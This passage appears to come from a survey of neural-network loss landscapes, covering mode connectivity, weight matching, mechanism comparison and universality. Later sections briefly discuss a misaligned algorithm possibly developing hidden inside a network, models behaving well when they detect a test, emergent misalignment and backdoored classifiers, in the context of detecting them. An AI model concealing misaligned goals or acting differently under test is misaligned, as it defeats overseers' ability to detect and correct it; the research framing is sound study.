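In a small made-up example, networks A and B each have two hidden units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. The (incoming, outgoing) weights are (2, 1) and (−1, 3) for A's units, and (−1.1, 2.8) and (1.9, 1.2) for B's. Pairing the units in the order given scores 0.6 + 1.7 = 2.3, while swapping B's units scores 5.0 + 9.5 = 14.5, so we swap them. On the input −1, A outputs 3 and B outputs 3.08. A network with the average of their weights outputs 0 before the swap and about 3.05 after it.

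### One network joined to all the others

Reordering neurons has fully removed the loss barrier only in some cases. Ainsworth and colleagues removed it between two separately trained copies of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. These networks were 32 times wider than usual, and barriers remained between narrower ones.

Sonthalia and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker conjecture, that the solutions form a star domain. A star domain contains at least one point from which the straight line to every other point stays inside the set. If the conjecture is right, any two solutions connect through this "star" network along two straight segments, after suitable reordering of their neurons.

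To look for a star, they trained up to 50 ordinary networks with different seeds, then trained one more network. At each step, they picked an ordinary network and a random point on the line between it and the new network, and adjusted the new network to lower the loss at that point. They tested the result on networks they hadn't used in the search.

| Network and photographs | Barrier, two ordinary networks | Barrier, star and ordinary network | Training loss, ordinary network | Training loss, star |
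|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 1.28 | 0.34 | 0.001 | 0.059 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.63 | 1.73 | 0.001 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 2.91 | 0.76 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 5.95 | 2.79 | 0.711 | 1.380 |

All these barriers were measured after weight matching. Barriers to the star are much lower than those between ordinary networks, but they don't disappear. On ImageNet, the loss between two ordinary networks peaks at about 6.7, close to the 6.9 expected from guessing evenly among the 1,000 categories. The peak is lower on the path to the star, but the star's own loss is almost twice that of an ordinary network, so it's debatable whether it counts as a solution. The evidence is best for wide networks. At eight times the usual width, one type of ResNet had barriers of roughly 0.012 between ordinary networks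 and 0.004 to the star.

### Wider symmetries in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind chatbots, have more ways to change their weights without changing their function. Each attention head, a part that selects which earlier words to use, multiplies two sets of weights together. We can multiply one set by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse without changing the product, much as 10a × b/10 = ab. We can also rotate the whole signal that passes from layer to layer if we make the right adjustments elsewhere.

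Theus and colleagues started with weight matching, then used gradient descent to refine the rotation, lowering the loss at random points near the middle of the line between the two networks. This removed the barrier between small six-layer vision transformers, but a barrier of 0.41 remained between two small GPT-2-style language models.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, adjusted both networks instead of one and used more of these symmetries. The last four rows of the table show their results.

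| Network | Barrier, no matching | Barrier, weight matching | Barrier, learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Large vision transformer, ImageNet | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 3.74 | not given | 0.18 |
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | 8.10 | not given | 1.53 |

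For the largest Pythia pair, perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) is about 13 at both ends of the line, falls to 9.7 a tenth of the way along, and then climbs to 15.7 in the middle. The dip probably occurs because Li and Shen tuned the matching on WikiText, the collection of Wikipedia articles they also used for the test. That tuning can improve the mixtures but can't change the networks at the ends. The loss in the middle is 0.18 higher than at the ends, but 0.48 higher than at the bottom of the dip.

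Mixing the networks also damaged their abilities. On a set of science questions, the 1-billion-weight Pythia model scored 83.9% and the matched mixture scored 64.4%. One model in each Pythia pair was trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection without duplicates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. OLMo's much higher barrier suggests that size alone doesn't determine whether a straight path exists.

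### Whether the low-loss set is one region

A curved path between two networks needs no matching. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Loss Space in Neural Networks is Continuous and Fully Connected*, looked for such paths by moving one network's weights towards another's in small steps. After each step, they rescaled the weights to keep their overall spread constant, then trained briefly to bring the loss back down.

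They ran the search 200 times for LeNet5, a small digit classifier, 40 times for ResNet-18 and 10 times for a compact transformer, each time between two networks trained from different random seeds. The training loss stayed below 0.1 on all the paths they report from these runs. For ResNet-18, they had to move the layers one at a time in a suitable order. The search at first failed for ResNet-18 networks that had trained with Adam and ended in sharp, narrow low points, but different training settings fixed this.

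This is good evidence that one connected region contains most of the solutions that a given training recipe finds, but it doesn't establish the title's stronger claim. Even 200 successes out of 200 are compatible with a failure rate of about 1.5%, and solutions that training never reaches might lie outside that region.

Solution sets can split into disconnected regions when a network has little spare capacity. Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023), in *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, used methods from statistical physics to study a single neuron with continuous weights of fixed overall size. The possible weights form a sphere, and each training example removes a round patch from it. In the version they studied, each patch covers less than half the sphere, which leaves a sphere with holes. They calculated that once there are enough examples per weight, the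 robust solutions, which lie in wide flat regions, split into disconnected pieces. Less robust solutions still exist beyond that point, each with many others around it. The calculation assumes random examples and an extremely large number of weights.

Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, saw a milder effect in a network with 50 hidden units and 1,000 trainable weights. Each unit had its own inputs, so reordering the units played no part. With about 1.8 random examples per weight, close to the most that gradient descent could fit, the solutions it found lay at the ends of spikes, but winding paths through a narrow central region still joined them. With far fewer examples, the region became flat and star-shaped.

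### Tiny early changes and different basins

Even if one connected region contains the solutions, separate runs can settle in different basins within it. In the two-unit model, if the second unit's weights stay at zero, gradient descent takes the first unit from (0.001, 0.001) to (1, 1), but from (−0.001, −0.001) to (−1, −1). A change of 0.002 in each starting weight decides the outcome, but once the weights have grown to 0.5, the same change no longer affects which solution the run reaches.

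Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found similar behaviour in ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They trained two copies from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order, but altered one copy's weights at a chosen moment. Changing a single weight at the very start was enough to produce a barrier between the finished networks. The same changes made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. After the halfway point, only very large changes produced any barrier. Using a wider, shallower network and starting training more slowly each reduced the early sensitivity, but even together they didn't eliminate it.

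Weight matching failed to lower these barriers, and Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions. They also found that the copies' internal signals differed more when the barriers were higher. But weight matching also failed to lower the barrier between Li and Shen's large vision transformers, and learned matching then removed most of it. The failure of weight matching is therefore, by itself, only weak evidence that networks have learned different functions.

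Runs that separate after the sensitive period usually have a straight low-loss path between them. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) confirms this for ResNets and measures the curvature of the loss along such paths. If a path narrows in the middle, random noise can keep a run near one end even though the loss along the path is flat. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, these narrow stretches had a relatively larger effect late in training.

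Post-training starts from a pretrained network, so we might expect separate runs to end up joined by paths of low loss. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were far less sensitive than randomly initialized ones, but longer pretraining didn't always help. When they adapted BERT to two tasks of judging whether one text follows from another, the most heavily pretrained version had the highest barriers. Longer pretraining also made OLMo more sensitive in some cases when it was adapted to maths problems.

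### Walking to a network people can understand

Some alignment researchers have hoped to start from a trained network and move through connected solutions to one that works equally well but is easier to interpret. They call the set of networks with the lowest possible loss the Rashomon manifold. They would use the curvature of the loss to find directions that stay on the manifold.

In the two-unit model, suppose training ends at t = π/4, where both units contribute to the output. We can follow the zero-loss path to (1, 1, 0, 0), where the second unit contributes nothing, and delete that unit to get a simpler model with the same output. The researchers suggested pruning real networks the same way, but they only went as far as finding a low-loss curve between two image classifiers with about 270,000 weights each.

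The safety problem is that the simpler network might behave differently from the original on unfamiliar inputs, perhaps because its mechanism changed along the way. If so, understanding the simpler network wouldn't tell us what the original would do. Developers could use the simpler network instead, but they'd have to test its behaviour from scratch.

### Whether aligned solutions are connected too

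A connected set can have a disconnected subset. Combining the two-unit model with the earlier two-weight model gives an example. Suppose the first unit takes x1 as input and the second takes x2, so the output is a1·b1·x1 + a2·b2·x2. In training, x1 always equals x2 and the target is x1. The solutions again satisfy a1·b1 + a2·b2 = 1 and form one connected set.

On the new input (1, 0), the model outputs a1·b1, which must again be within 0.1 of 1 for the model to be aligned. Neither a1 nor b1 can pass through zero, so the aligned solutions form two separate pieces. On the zero-loss path from the start of this section, the model is aligned only for about the first 18 and the last 18 of the 180 degrees. At the midpoint, it outputs x2, which is the wrong rule, although the training loss is still zero.

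This particular split is harmless because the two pieces contain the same functions, and a third unit that also took x1 as input would join them. The example suggests that aligned solutions might be connected if developers could turn everything they want into training examples. The aligned solutions would then be the low-loss solutions for a larger dataset, and the evidence for low-loss paths would apply to them, provided the network had enough spare capacity to fit the extra examples.

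Developers don't have such a dataset, and a path that keeps the loss low on one set of examples can fail on others. The loss on new photographs rose between the two ends of Tian and colleagues' ResNet-18 paths, even though the training loss stayed low. Draxler's method often finds paths that keep the loss low on new photographs too, so a better path may well exist. But to find a path through aligned networks, developers would need a way to tell at each step whether the network was still aligned.

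## Whether networks joined by a simple path work in the same way

A rise in loss along the straight line between two networks might help developers tell that the networks work differently. But low loss along the line does not show that they work alike. In the two-weight model, the loss does not rise between (1, 0) and (0, 1), although the first relies on x1 and the second on x2.

The first idea is harder to dismiss. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) conjecture that if no straight low-loss path joins two solutions, the networks must have different mechanisms. They allow for symmetries such as reordered units. Otherwise the conjecture would be false, because the one-unit models (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) compute the same function but have a huge loss barrier on the straight path between them.

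### What counts as the same mechanism

Lubana and colleagues define mechanisms by how networks respond to altered inputs. They treat each input as the product of several independent attributes, such as an object's shape and the background behind it. An intervention sets one attribute to a new value and leaves the other attributes and the expected answer alone. A network is invariant to attribute i if

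loss on the original data = average, over values α, of the loss on the data with attribute i set to α.

Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same attributes. Researchers can check the attributes one at a time, because a network that is invariant to two attributes separately is also invariant to both together.

In the two-weight model, suppose we replace x2 with random numbers and keep the target the same. The solution (1, 0) still has zero loss, but (0, 1) doesn't. If we randomise x1 instead, only (0, 1) still has zero loss, so the two solutions are mechanistically dissimilar.

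The definition is rather coarse. The solutions (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3) count as similar because both get worse when either input changes, yet they give different answers to the new input (1, 0). The definition also depends on someone listing the right attributes. The maze agents would have seemed to share a mechanism before anyone tested them on pure red and pure green lines. And because the definition is based only on a network's answers, it covers which features the network relies on but not how the network combines them.

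### Planting a shortcut

Real photographs don't come with a list of independent attributes, so Lubana and colleagues added an attribute to the CIFAR-10 photographs, which show ten categories of object. The attribute was a box of 3 by 3 pixels whose position depended on the category. A network could then identify the category from either the object or the box. The box is much easier to learn, so networks trained with boxes relied on them, while networks trained without boxes had to use the objects.

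Straight lines between the two kinds of network crossed barriers, even after the researchers reordered one network's units to match the other's. But they easily found low-loss curves of the form

(1 − t)²·θ1 + 2t(1 − t)·θ12 + t²·θ2, for t from 0 to 1,

where θ1 and θ2 are the two networks' weights and θ12 is a third setting that they adjusted to keep the loss low along the curve. A simple path can therefore join networks that rely on entirely different features, provided that the path may bend.

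The model that outputs a1·b1·x1 + a2·b2·x2 behaves in the same way. Its solution (1, 1, 0, 0) uses only x1, and its solution (0, 0, 1, 1) uses only x2. The zero-loss curve described earlier joins them, but halfway along the straight line between them, all four weights are 0.5 and the output is half of what it should be. These two solutions compute the same functions as (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the two-weight model, which has no barrier. Whether a difference in mechanism produces a barrier therefore depends partly on how the network is built.

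Lubana and colleagues also offer a proof that a low-loss path always exists between such networks if they are large enough. A commenter on the forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* objected that the proof relied on a result for networks with only one solution apart from reordering, which could not have different mechanisms. The commenter later concluded that a second result cited in the proof does support the claim, but only for networks with a layer of two hidden units per training example. The curves found in the experiments do not depend on the proof.

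The evidence so far shows that networks with different mechanisms had barriers between them. The conjecture is the converse, that networks with a barrier between them have different mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further on new data. They took networks trained on photographs with boxes and trained them for another 100 passes through photographs without boxes.

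With a small or medium learning rate (the size of each training step), a straight low-loss path usually still connected the network to its earlier version, and the network kept relying on the box whenever one appeared. With a large learning rate, a barrier formed between the two versions and the network stopped relying on the box. A barrier formed even at small learning rates if the box had perfectly predicted the category in the first round of training. In that case, the network had learned nothing useful about the objects, so its mechanism had to change.

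These results support the conjecture, but Lubana and colleagues prove it only for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, still describes it as a conjecture.

It's also difficult to refute. If two networks seem to rely on the same features but have a barrier between them, a defender can say that the researchers missed a symmetry or didn't test some attribute. Researchers do sometimes miss a symmetry. Theus and colleagues lowered the barrier between their GPT-2-style models mainly by refining the rotation, so someone who had only reordered the units would have attributed the whole barrier to real differences between the networks.

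### Using a barrier to change a mechanism

Lubana and colleagues used the conjecture to design a method that removes a network's reliance on a shortcut. Connectivity-based fine-tuning starts from the network that relies on the box and minimises the sum of three terms:

1. The loss on a small set of photographs without boxes, which keeps the network accurate.
2. The distance between 1 and the loss on photographs with boxes at a random point on the straight line back to the original network. This pushes the loss on the line up towards 1, which creates a barrier of limited height.
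3. The average squared gap, across categories, between the network's internal signals for photographs with and without boxes. This pushes the network to treat the two alike.

In one experiment, 60% of the original training photographs had boxes, and the fine-tuning used 2,500 photographs without boxes. The table gives the average accuracy over three seeds.

| Test photographs | Ordinary fine-tuning | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
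|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in its usual place | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Usual box, random object | 83.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network performed well on photographs without boxes, but its accuracy fell sharply when a box was misplaced. In the last row, the expected answer is the category that the box indicates, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%, which only the second method achieved.

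The method worked less well on a dataset with 100 categories, where the colour and position of the box together indicated the category. When 90% of the original photographs had boxes, the new network still gave the category indicated by the box for 46.0% of photographs with random objects.

The third term counters the shortcut directly, so the method's success doesn't depend entirely on the barrier. Lubana and colleagues tried leaving out each of the two added terms and report that both matter. Like other uses of targeted data, the method works only on shortcuts that developers already know about.

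### Text classifiers in separate clusters

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) first looked for loss barriers between the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. They measured the loss along straight lines between the models.

Their measure, the convexity gap, is the largest barrier between any two points on the line. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 1. The ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never rises above its value at the ends. The convexity gap is 0.4 because the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.6 between the second and fourth points.

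A clustering method that used only these gaps split the models into groups of 88 and 12. Juneja and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other tasks: spotting duplicate questions and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The table compares the clusters on ordinary test data and on a harder, less familiar test. The first row gives accuracy, and the others give scores where 1 is perfect.

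| Task | Ordinary test, larger cluster | Ordinary test, smaller cluster | Unfamiliar test, larger cluster | Unfamiliar test, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Duplicate questions | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammar | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On the implication task, the unfamiliar test used word-overlap pairs, such as the doctor-and-lawyer sentences described earlier. The 12 models in the smaller cluster mostly ignored word order and wrongly accepted these pairs. The other 88 were more sensitive to syntax, but they tended to use a different shortcut, accepting any clause contained in the first sentence even when the sentence didn't imply it. For example, "If the judge slept, the actor left" doesn't imply that the judge slept. Models that avoided this mistake were more often in the smaller cluster, so neither cluster consists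 of models that learned to judge implication correctly.

A model's cluster only partly predicts its behaviour. All 12 models in the smaller cluster scored below about 16% on the word-overlap pairs. Scores in the larger cluster had a standard deviation of 11 points, so if they followed a normal distribution, eight or nine of its models would have scored that low too. Juneja and colleagues also compared accuracy with each model's position relative to the two clusters. When they measured convexity gaps on 256 examples, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.65, which accounts for about 42% of the variation. The correlation was stronger with 512 examples. It fell to 0.49, or about 24% of the variation, when they used the ordinary barrier instead of the convexity gap.

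The flatness of the loss around a model was a poor guide. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found the same for 50 of these BERT models. The deliberately poisoned networks described earlier were in noticeably smaller regions, but such measurements may not reveal much about differences that arise in ordinary training.

The other two tasks give weaker support. On the duplicate-question task, the clusters differed by seven standard deviations on the ordinary test and only 2.4 on the unfamiliar one, so an ordinary test score would have separated them at least as well. On the grammar task, the smaller cluster did better than the rest on unfamiliar sentences, but it contained only one of the 48 models.

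Juneja and colleagues found no reordering of units that would explain the barriers, although they may have missed one. Plain distance between models in weight space also predicted their behaviour well. The barriers may therefore matter mainly because they keep models apart during training. On the duplicate-question task, models near the edge of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one as training continued, while those near its centre moved further into the smaller cluster.

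On the implication task, low-loss curves joined the clusters, but many networks along these curves did badly on the word-overlap pairs. Ordinary training put 88 of 100 models in the cluster that did better on those pairs, even though the low-loss region also contains many worse networks. This is a small example of training favouring one kind of solution for reasons other than its loss.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the same models, joined the early layers of one to the later layers of a second, and checked whether the hybrid still worked. Among the ten best and ten worst models on the word-overlap pairs, early layers were interchangeable. Once more than three quarters of the layers came from the first model, hybrids of a good and a bad model lost accuracy, while hybrids of two good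 or two bad models lost little. The two strategies apparently share most of their processing and differ near the end.

### Later evidence from language models

The clusters don't appear in every language model. Juneja and colleagues found none in RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but had more pretraining and did better on the word-overlap pairs. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, another forum post, suggests that longer pretraining makes fine-tuning runs settle on the same mechanism. The post treats the RoBERTa models as linked by straight low-loss paths, but Juneja and colleagues report barriers similar in size to BERT's. In 2025 experiments by Kwok and colleagues, the most heavily pretrained version of BERT had the highest barriers, which also counts against a simple rule that more pretraining lowers them.

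Recent examples show that quite different language models can lie on a good straight path. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) mixed the weights of a model's "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions and obtained models that worked well. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) tested opposed goals by fine-tuning one copy of a motion-generating model to produce adversarial scenarios and another to produce realistic ones. Mixtures of the two sets of weights earned more reward than the average of the two copies' rewards. These results show that a missing barrier is weak evidence that two networks work in the same way. They don't contradict the conjecture, which applies only when there is a barrier.

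Networks joined by a straight low-loss path seem to have compatible internals. According to *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, averaging the weights of two such networks produces a network whose signals, in almost every layer, are close to an average of the originals' signals. This is different from having the same mechanism, as the two-weight model shows.

Yang and Park (2026) provide newer evidence that models that behave similarly can differ internally. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, they pretrained 278 small language models with different seeds on statements about cities, such as the distance between two of them. The final losses were all within 5% of each other. They then taught each model to calculate angles using four cities that were all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on mixtures of the two. Accuracy on the mixtures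 ranged from 7% to 50%, although many of the models that failed had learned the unmixed problems just as well.

To find the cause, Yang and Park trained two of the bad models to imitate one of the best. Copying its outputs brought their predictions closer to the good model's but didn't help with the mixed problems. Copying its internal representation of the cities raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. The important difference was therefore inside the models. Lubana's definition could miss such a difference if the two models responded alike to every intervention before the new task was introduced.

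Yang and Park also found that models whose weights changed least during fine-tuning tended to generalise best. This fits with Lubana's finding that gentle fine-tuning preserved the old mechanism. Preserving that mechanism helps only if pretraining produced a good one.

### A general algorithm that grows beneath another

The forum post on visible basins challenges the idea that each algorithm has its own basin. It starts from grokking, the behaviour of the network that memorised arithmetic problems long before it could solve new ones. In the usual picture, the network reaches a basin for memorising, drifts along the bottom and eventually reaches a separate basin for the general method.

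But when Neel Nanda and colleagues examined such a network, they found that the parts of the general method began forming almost from the start of training. Training improved both memorisation and the general method at once. Memorisation was quicker to learn and determined the network's answers for a long time, while the general method improved with little visible effect.

The training loss can stay the same while a network switches from memorising to a general method, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the memorising part adds 10 points to the correct answer on a training problem, and the general part adds 1. On a new problem, the memorising part adds its 10 points to a wrong answer, so the network fails. Later, the memorising part adds 1 point and the general part adds 10. The correct answer on a training problem still gets 11 points, so the training loss hasn't changed, but the network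 now solves new problems. If each contribution depends on a single weight and one falls as fast as the other rises, the total stays at 11 along the straight line between the two stages, so no barrier separates the two algorithms.

One commenter defended the usual picture by defining a basin more strictly, so that all its points implement exactly the same algorithm. On this definition, the network passes through dozens of basins as it adds and removes small mechanisms. But this makes the link between basins and algorithms true only by definition, and measuring the training loss alone wouldn't reveal the boundaries between these basins.

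Another commenter thought the two studies contradict the post, because they seem to show that networks share a basin if and only if they generalise alike. A reply pointed out that both studies concern straight paths, and that Lubana and colleagues found curved paths between networks with different mechanisms. The reply seems right. Training rarely follows a straight line, so a network could change algorithms gradually even if there is a barrier on the straight path.

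The BERT results fit the post in one respect. Models near the boundary between the clusters behaved a little like models on the other side, which suggests that a single network can mix two strategies. The post conflicts instead with the view that a missing barrier proves a shared algorithm. How far the grokking result applies to language models is uncertain, and the post notes that the arithmetic network had far more spare capacity than they do.

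The post concludes, worryingly for alignment, that if a misaligned algorithm could achieve a lower loss, it might develop slowly inside a network while a well-behaved algorithm still produced the answers. This is speculative, but a barrier test at that stage might well not detect the misaligned algorithm.

### Comparing an aligned network with a misaligned one

A barrier test for alignment could copy the design of the BERT experiment. Researchers would fine-tune many copies of one pretrained model, deliberately give some of them a bad goal, and make sure all copies had about the same loss on the same ordinary data. After matching symmetries, they would measure the barrier between two aligned copies, between two misaligned copies, and between one of each, repeating this for many pairs.

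If only the mixed pairs had barriers, developers could check a new model for bad behaviour by comparing it with these reference copies, without having to find an input that triggers the behaviour. This would be valuable if the model behaved well whenever it detected signs of a test. Juneja and colleagues provided some support for this idea by using only gaps in the training loss to predict how BERT models handled the word-overlap pairs.

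A barrier between a new model and an aligned copy wouldn't prove the new model was misaligned, because the two might differ harmlessly or the researchers might have missed a symmetry. The absence of a barrier would be even less informative, since a model with a bad goal might be joined to an aligned one by a straight low-loss path, as the models with opposed goals were. The reference copies would also contain only the bad goals researchers had thought to give them.

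Nobody appears to have published such a test for language models. The closest work on image classifiers, *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024), reports that barriers separate tampered networks from cleaned ones, but it measures errors on tampered inputs rather than the training loss. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) follows the straight line from a base language model to its chat version, but it tracks how the model's internal signals separate safe from unsafe requests.

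In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, which also made it behave badly on unrelated questions. They varied how the learning rate rose and fell, hoping that some runs would reach a different low point with the same loss but better behaviour. None clearly did. They couldn't tell whether the runs had all reached the same low point or several that were equally bad. Measuring the loss barriers between the runs could help settle this.

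*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) used fine-tuning to move models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. The easy switching might mean that no high loss barrier separates aligned from misaligned weights, but training can also go around a barrier. Checking for one would still require measuring the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

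## Whether separate runs build the same internal mechanisms

A loss barrier gives only indirect evidence about mechanisms. Researchers can also compare the internal parts of two networks directly. Many hope to find universality, meaning that networks trained on similar data develop similar parts. What developers learn about one model will then help them understand the next. Otherwise, they may have to start their analysis again after every training run.

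### Matching, tracing and swapping

One approach is to look for matching parts. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this for attention heads. For any prompt, a head produces a table of how strongly it links each token to each earlier one. Bali and colleagues compared two heads by the cosine similarity of their tables,

u·v / (|u|·|v|),

where u and v are the tables written out as lists of numbers. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they don't overlap at all. For each head, they averaged this score over many prompts and took the best match in the same layer of another run, so the order of the heads didn't matter.

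The score can make heads look more alike than they are. The first token has nothing before it, so every head must link it to itself. On a prompt of two tokens, one head might link the second token to the first while another links it to itself. These heads differ as much as possible, but their similarity is still 0.5. On a prompt of 50 tokens, the forced agreement adds only 0.02 to the similarity. This may partly explain why Bali and colleagues found that matches got worse as prompts got longer. Matching tables also doesn't show what each head does with the information it selects.

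A second approach traces which parts of a network cause an answer by disabling a part and checking whether the answer changes. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used it to study how Pythia models distinguish the lamb in "marinated lamb" from the one in "friendly lamb". In a model with 14 million weights, disabling two attention heads that link the noun to its adjective clearly hurt performance. In a model with 410 million weights, disabling six such heads had an effect about 30 times smaller. Other heads in the larger model may do overlapping work, and tracing can miss a part when others can do the same job.

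It's also easy to misjudge what a part does. One of the two heads in the small model seemed to pick out the adjective. But when Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the head linked "lamb" mainly to "of", so it had mostly been picking out the preceding word.

Researchers can also copy internal signals from one network into another while the second is running. If the second network still works, the corresponding parts of the two networks probably do similar jobs, though they might do them by different calculations. A swap can also fail between networks with the same mechanism, because separately trained networks usually store the same information in different directions.

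### Two ways to add on a clock

The best-known dispute about universality concerns modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Clocks use p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues found a network that seemed to add in much the way a clock does. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) then described equally accurate networks that seemed to use another method.

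Both methods place each number on a circle. The number a sits at an angle of 360°·k·a/p, where k is a whole number that the network learns during training. With p = 12 and k = 1, the number 10 sits at 300°, which is the point (0.5, −0.866). The number 3 sits at 90°, which is the point (0, 1).

The clock algorithm adds the two angles, A and B, by multiplying coordinates:

cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B = 0.5·0 + 0.866·1 = 0.866

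sin(A + B) = sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B = −0.866·0 + 0.5·1 = 0.5.

The point (0.866, 0.5) is at 30°, which is the position of 1.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint is (0.250, 0.067), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this by roughly doubling the angle, using the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For a midpoint (x, y), a simple version calculates

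|x| − |y| = 0.183 and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 = 0.095.

The point (0.183, 0.095) is at about 27°, and the nearest number is 1, at 30°. The networks that Zhong and colleagues examined used a more elaborate version of this calculation.

The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks get around this by using several circles with different values of k, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed everything except one circle from a pizza network trained with p = 59, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a clock network with three circles got every sum right.

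Which algorithm a network learns depends heavily on its design. The clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention can provide, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied the amount of attention from none (every token gets equal weight) to the normal level. Networks with little attention mostly learned the pizza and those with more learned the clock, though wider networks needed more attention to learn the clock. They report that the starting weights matter too, but they also varied the design from run to run, so it's hard to tell how much of the variety came from the seed.

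Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers placed the numbers on circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left studying these arrangements for later work.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute the division into clocks and pizzas. They grouped the neurons that use the same value of k and studied the shape that each group's signals form over all possible sums. In experiments with 703 trained networks, designs with and without normal attention both produced nearly the same flat disc, which is the pizza's shape. They also found the disc in a network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of a clock. But networks that received the two numbers side by side, instead of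 added together, formed the surface of a doughnut.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 7 is the only number below 12 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and together the groups leave only one.

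These networks therefore look alike if we describe the algorithm abstractly, but less alike if we compare how they respond to small changes. In the pizza network above, nudging one number's position had almost the same effect on the output as nudging the other's, with a similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.33 in the clock network. For alignment, the useful description is the one that lets us predict what a network will do on unfamiliar inputs. We can't learn which description that is from modular addition, because with p = 59 there are only 3,481 possible input pairs and all these networks add them correctly.

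### The same jobs in different places

Small language models trained from different seeds tend to develop the same abilities in a similar order. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied four runs of a model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. For each token in a large sample of text, they estimated how changes to each head's weights would affect the model's prediction of that token. This gave 16 numbers per token, which they plotted using a standard dimensionality reduction method.

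All four pictures showed the same long, thin shape, with word beginnings, word endings and repeated phrases in similar places. But the heads that performed particular functions differed. Induction heads continue a repeated phrase, so that after "the cat … the" the model predicts "cat". They depend on heads in the first layer that link each token to the one before it. The table gives the head numbers for each function.

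| Seed | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

The head numbers are arbitrary, because heads, like neurons, have no fixed order within a layer. But two of the runs used two heads for each job while the other two used one, and reordering them can't explain that difference. The runs also differed in how they learned to handle long stretches of blank space.

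The shared shape is limited evidence of universality. In the first run, a single axis accounted for 95% of the variation between tokens. It mostly separated tokens that the heads generally make more likely from those they make less likely. Four runs could share this axis and still differ in many smaller ways. The flattening method can also distort distances, although Wang and colleagues ignored any pattern that disappeared when they changed its settings.

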